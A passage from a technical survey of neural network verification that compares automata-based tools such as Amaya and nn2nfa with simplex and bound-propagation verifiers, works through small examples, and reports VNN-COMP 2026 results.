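| Princess | 50 | 1.14 s | 13 |

The medians leave out timeouts, which favours solvers that failed on the harder formulas.

On the coin problem, cvc5 already fails for coins of 3 and 5, and Z3 fails soon after. LASH solves 46 of the 55 formulas, and Amaya does equally well with and without its optimisations, so the advantage comes from the basic automata method. Current SMT solvers mostly handle quantifiers with incomplete techniques, such as trying selected values for the variables. An automata solver instead deletes the tracks of u and v, which gives one automaton for all payable amounts.

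On the 372 program formulas, Amaya had the fewest timeouts and solved six that none of the SMT solvers could, but Z3 did better on 338. Z3 and cvc5 were typically either ten to a hundred times faster than Amaya or timed out. Amaya did poorly on another set, whose formulas have simple arithmetic but a complicated Boolean structure, solving 46 of 196 with a makeshift treatment of Boolean variables.

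Without its optimisations, Amaya had 56 more timeouts on the program formulas. The optimisations help because the largest intermediate automaton that the basic method builds is usually several orders of magnitude larger than the minimal automaton for the whole formula. Amaya avoids building some of these large intermediate automata by simplifying states as it creates them.

This gap can be even wider in network verification. If a property holds, the final automaton accepts nothing and needs only one state, however large the network's automaton was. But Amaya's method cannot be applied directly, because it reads numbers starting from the last digit, and an infinite word has no last digit.

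It is also unclear whether automata would outperform SMT solvers on quantified questions about networks with real inputs, because other methods handle reals more easily than integers.

### A prototype for networks

The first version of the paper by Sälzer and colleagues included a proof-of-concept tool, nn2nfa, which translates networks into automata on finite words. It accepts only integer inputs, and all weights and biases must be +1 or −1, so every value in the network is an integer.

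The tool has several optimisations:

- It gives each automaton only the tracks that it needs. An automaton for multiplication, for instance, has two tracks, however many the network has.
- In an addition, only the number of 1s among the summands' digits matters, not which summands they belong to. A transition label therefore consists of this number and the digit of the result, and it replaces exponentially many columns.
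- It builds multiplication automata directly instead of doubling and adding.
- It merges equivalent states after each step that may create them. Finding the smallest nondeterministic automaton is PSPACE-hard, so the tool uses a faster method that may miss some mergers.

Sälzer and colleagues tested their implementation on random networks with one input, one output and one to five hidden layers of two neurons each. The largest had only about ten neurons and at most 31 weights and biases. Without merging, the construction time and the numbers of states and transitions grew exponentially with the number of layers. For five networks with four hidden layers, merging removed from 80% to more than 90% of the states.

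It makes sense that so many states were redundant, because these networks compute functions of a single variable with a few linear pieces. Each layer after the first can at most double the steepest slope, so all the slopes are small integers. A small automaton can represent such a function, but the construction first combines the states of all the neurons' automata.

Sälzer and colleagues call their general construction "conceptual rather than practical" and say that useful tools will require further work.

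### What finite words give up

Restricting the inputs to integers can hide counterexamples. Consider this network, which has the form that nn2nfa accepts:

N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1) − 1

Suppose an output of 0 is unsafe. The network outputs −1 for integers x ≤ −1 and at least 1 for integers x ≥ 0, so the automaton for violations accepts nothing. But N(−½) = 0, so the network is unsafe if its inputs can be real numbers.

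The counterexamples nn2nfa finds are all genuine, but it can miss some unless the inputs are integers, as pixel values are. Cutting off the words of a real-number automaton at the radix point misses no counterexamples but can produce spurious ones.

Allowing a fixed number of fraction digits would help in this example, but it would still miss inputs such as ⅔, whose binary expansion never ends. Fractional weights are also a problem because multiplying by ½ can require one more digit, so a value in a later layer may have no exact encoding of the permitted length. Unless the automaton rounds, it then accepts no output for that input, even though the network produces one.

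In return, finite words make the tool easier to write, because standard automata libraries support them. They probably don't make the automata much smaller, since in LASH, weak automata for integer sets were similar in size to finite-word automata. Both kinds grow mainly because they combine the states of many neurons.

### How the verifiers in use work

Most other verifiers search for a counterexample by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose we want to know whether the maximum network can output 1.1 or more when both inputs are between 0 and 1. In this range h₂ is x₂ and h₃ is 0, so the output is h₁ + x₂. Only h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can be either active or inactive.

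**Simplex with case splitting.** Guy Katz and co-authors introduced Reluplex in 2017, and Marabou is its successor. Both build on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. They first treat the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables with only linear conditions. Simplex might return x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and h₁ = 0.6, which gives an output of 1.1. But h₁ should be ReLU(0) = 0, so the solver changes one of the values and uses simplex to restore the linear conditions. If repairs to the same neuron keep failing, the solver splits the problem into an active case, where the output is x₁, and an inactive case, where it is x₂. The output can't reach 1.1 in either case, so no counterexample exists. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, but the solver can often rule out many of them at once.

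α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Simple interval arithmetic gives h₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, so the output h₁ + x₂ is at most 2. To get tighter bounds, α,β-CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Since x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5. This is still too loose to prove the property, so the verifier computes separate bounds for x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The upper bound is 1 in both cases, which proves the property. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent, and the β for parameters that bring the conditions of each split into the bounds. Most of the computation is matrix arithmetic, so a GPU can process many cases in parallel.

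### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or give a counterexample. The regular track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. These are the results of the top four tools and of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline:

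| Tool | Tasks solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The last column includes counterexamples that were missing. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the tasks. It had also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Marabou is not in either year's results, but NeuralSAT continues the idea of an SMT solver for networks by combining bounds with a technique from logic solvers that learns from failed cases.

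The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs. Some of the VGG-16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, so its inclusion doesn't show that verifiers can prove arbitrary properties of a network that size.

SuperSimple gives an idea of how hard the tasks are. It looks for counterexamples by following the network's gradient, then computes bounds like those of α,β-CROWN, but without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more advanced techniques matter mainly for proofs.

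Networks much smaller than VGG-16 can still be too hard to verify. One benchmark contains 60 robustness tasks for six image classifiers. Its designers included 18 of them because α,β-CROWN, in its standard configuration, had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds. Another benchmark encodes 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer, using an encoding similar to the one in the NP-hardness proof. The designers know which formulas are satisfiable, so they can use these networks to find bugs in verifiers.

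Two researchers wrote Vibecheck, which came second, using the AI coding tool Claude Code for two months. It combines mostly known techniques, including bound propagation and mixed integer programming. Its result suggests that writing a competitive verifier now takes much less programming effort than it used to. Automata tools, whose complicated algorithms have long discouraged implementers, may also have become easier to write, but better programming tools do not reduce the size of the smallest automaton for a network.

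### Comparing the methods

| | Automata | Simplex with case splitting | Bound propagation with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | any formula of linear arithmetic | is there a counterexample? | is there a counterexample? |
| Arithmetic | exact | usually floating-point | usually floating-point |
| Alternating quantifiers | yes | not directly | not directly |
| Smooth activations | only through approximations | only through approximations | yes, through linear bounds |
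| What one can reuse | an automaton for the whole network | little beyond bounds on neurons | bounds for one input region |
| Size of networks | about ten neurons (nn2nfa) | 300 neurons (Reluplex in 2017) | up to 138 million parameters (VNN-COMP) |

The sizes are not strictly comparable because nn2nfa represents a network on all integer inputs, whereas the competition's tasks usually concern a small region around one input.

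**Exactness.** In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of floating-point arithmetic, the same input in the competition could violate a property on one computer but not on another. They scored the tools with no tolerance and again with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong. The number of incorrect results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA, another verifier.

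If a tolerance enlarges the permitted input region, one tool can prove the original property while another finds a counterexample just outside the original region, and both answers count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required counterexamples to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If the output came within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property, the tool still received full points, but its answer did not count as evidence against a competing proof.

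An automaton for the exact network avoids these borderline cases, but running simplex with exact fractions also gives reliable answers. PyRAT accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU, which is closer to what users need than a proof about exact arithmetic.

VNN-LIB 2.0 now lets other verifiers accept queries about several networks at once. Two of the 2026 benchmarks, on isomorphic and monotonic versions of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, exist only in this format. α,β-CROWN scored best on every benchmark in the extended track, including these two.

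Automata have their clearest advantage on questions with alternating quantifiers, but they are not the only option there. The verifier NNV has an exact mode that follows the whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and represents the set of outputs as a collection of pieces with linear boundaries. In principle, one could decide surjectivity by checking whether these pieces cover the output space. There can be exponentially many pieces, but unlike the number of states in an automaton, their number does not depend on how many digits the weights have.

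Like automata, NNV's exact mode can compute all the inputs that violate a property. But a deterministic weak automaton has a unique minimal form, whereas two very different collections of pieces can describe the same set. This would make automata useful for comparing many networks or storing results, provided that one can build them.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are among the smallest realistic benchmarks. They have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. If the weights of each neuron have a common denominator of 2²⁷, a layer of 50 neurons has more than 10⁴⁰⁶ combinations of live remainders. Rounding the weights to multiples of 1/128 still leaves up to about 10¹⁹⁰ combinations for a layer with 50 inputs. Some of these combinations may never occur, and minimisation may merge many of those that do. But nn2nfa builds states first and merges them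 afterwards, so it could not reach the merging step at this scale. A practical tool would have to avoid creating most of these states.
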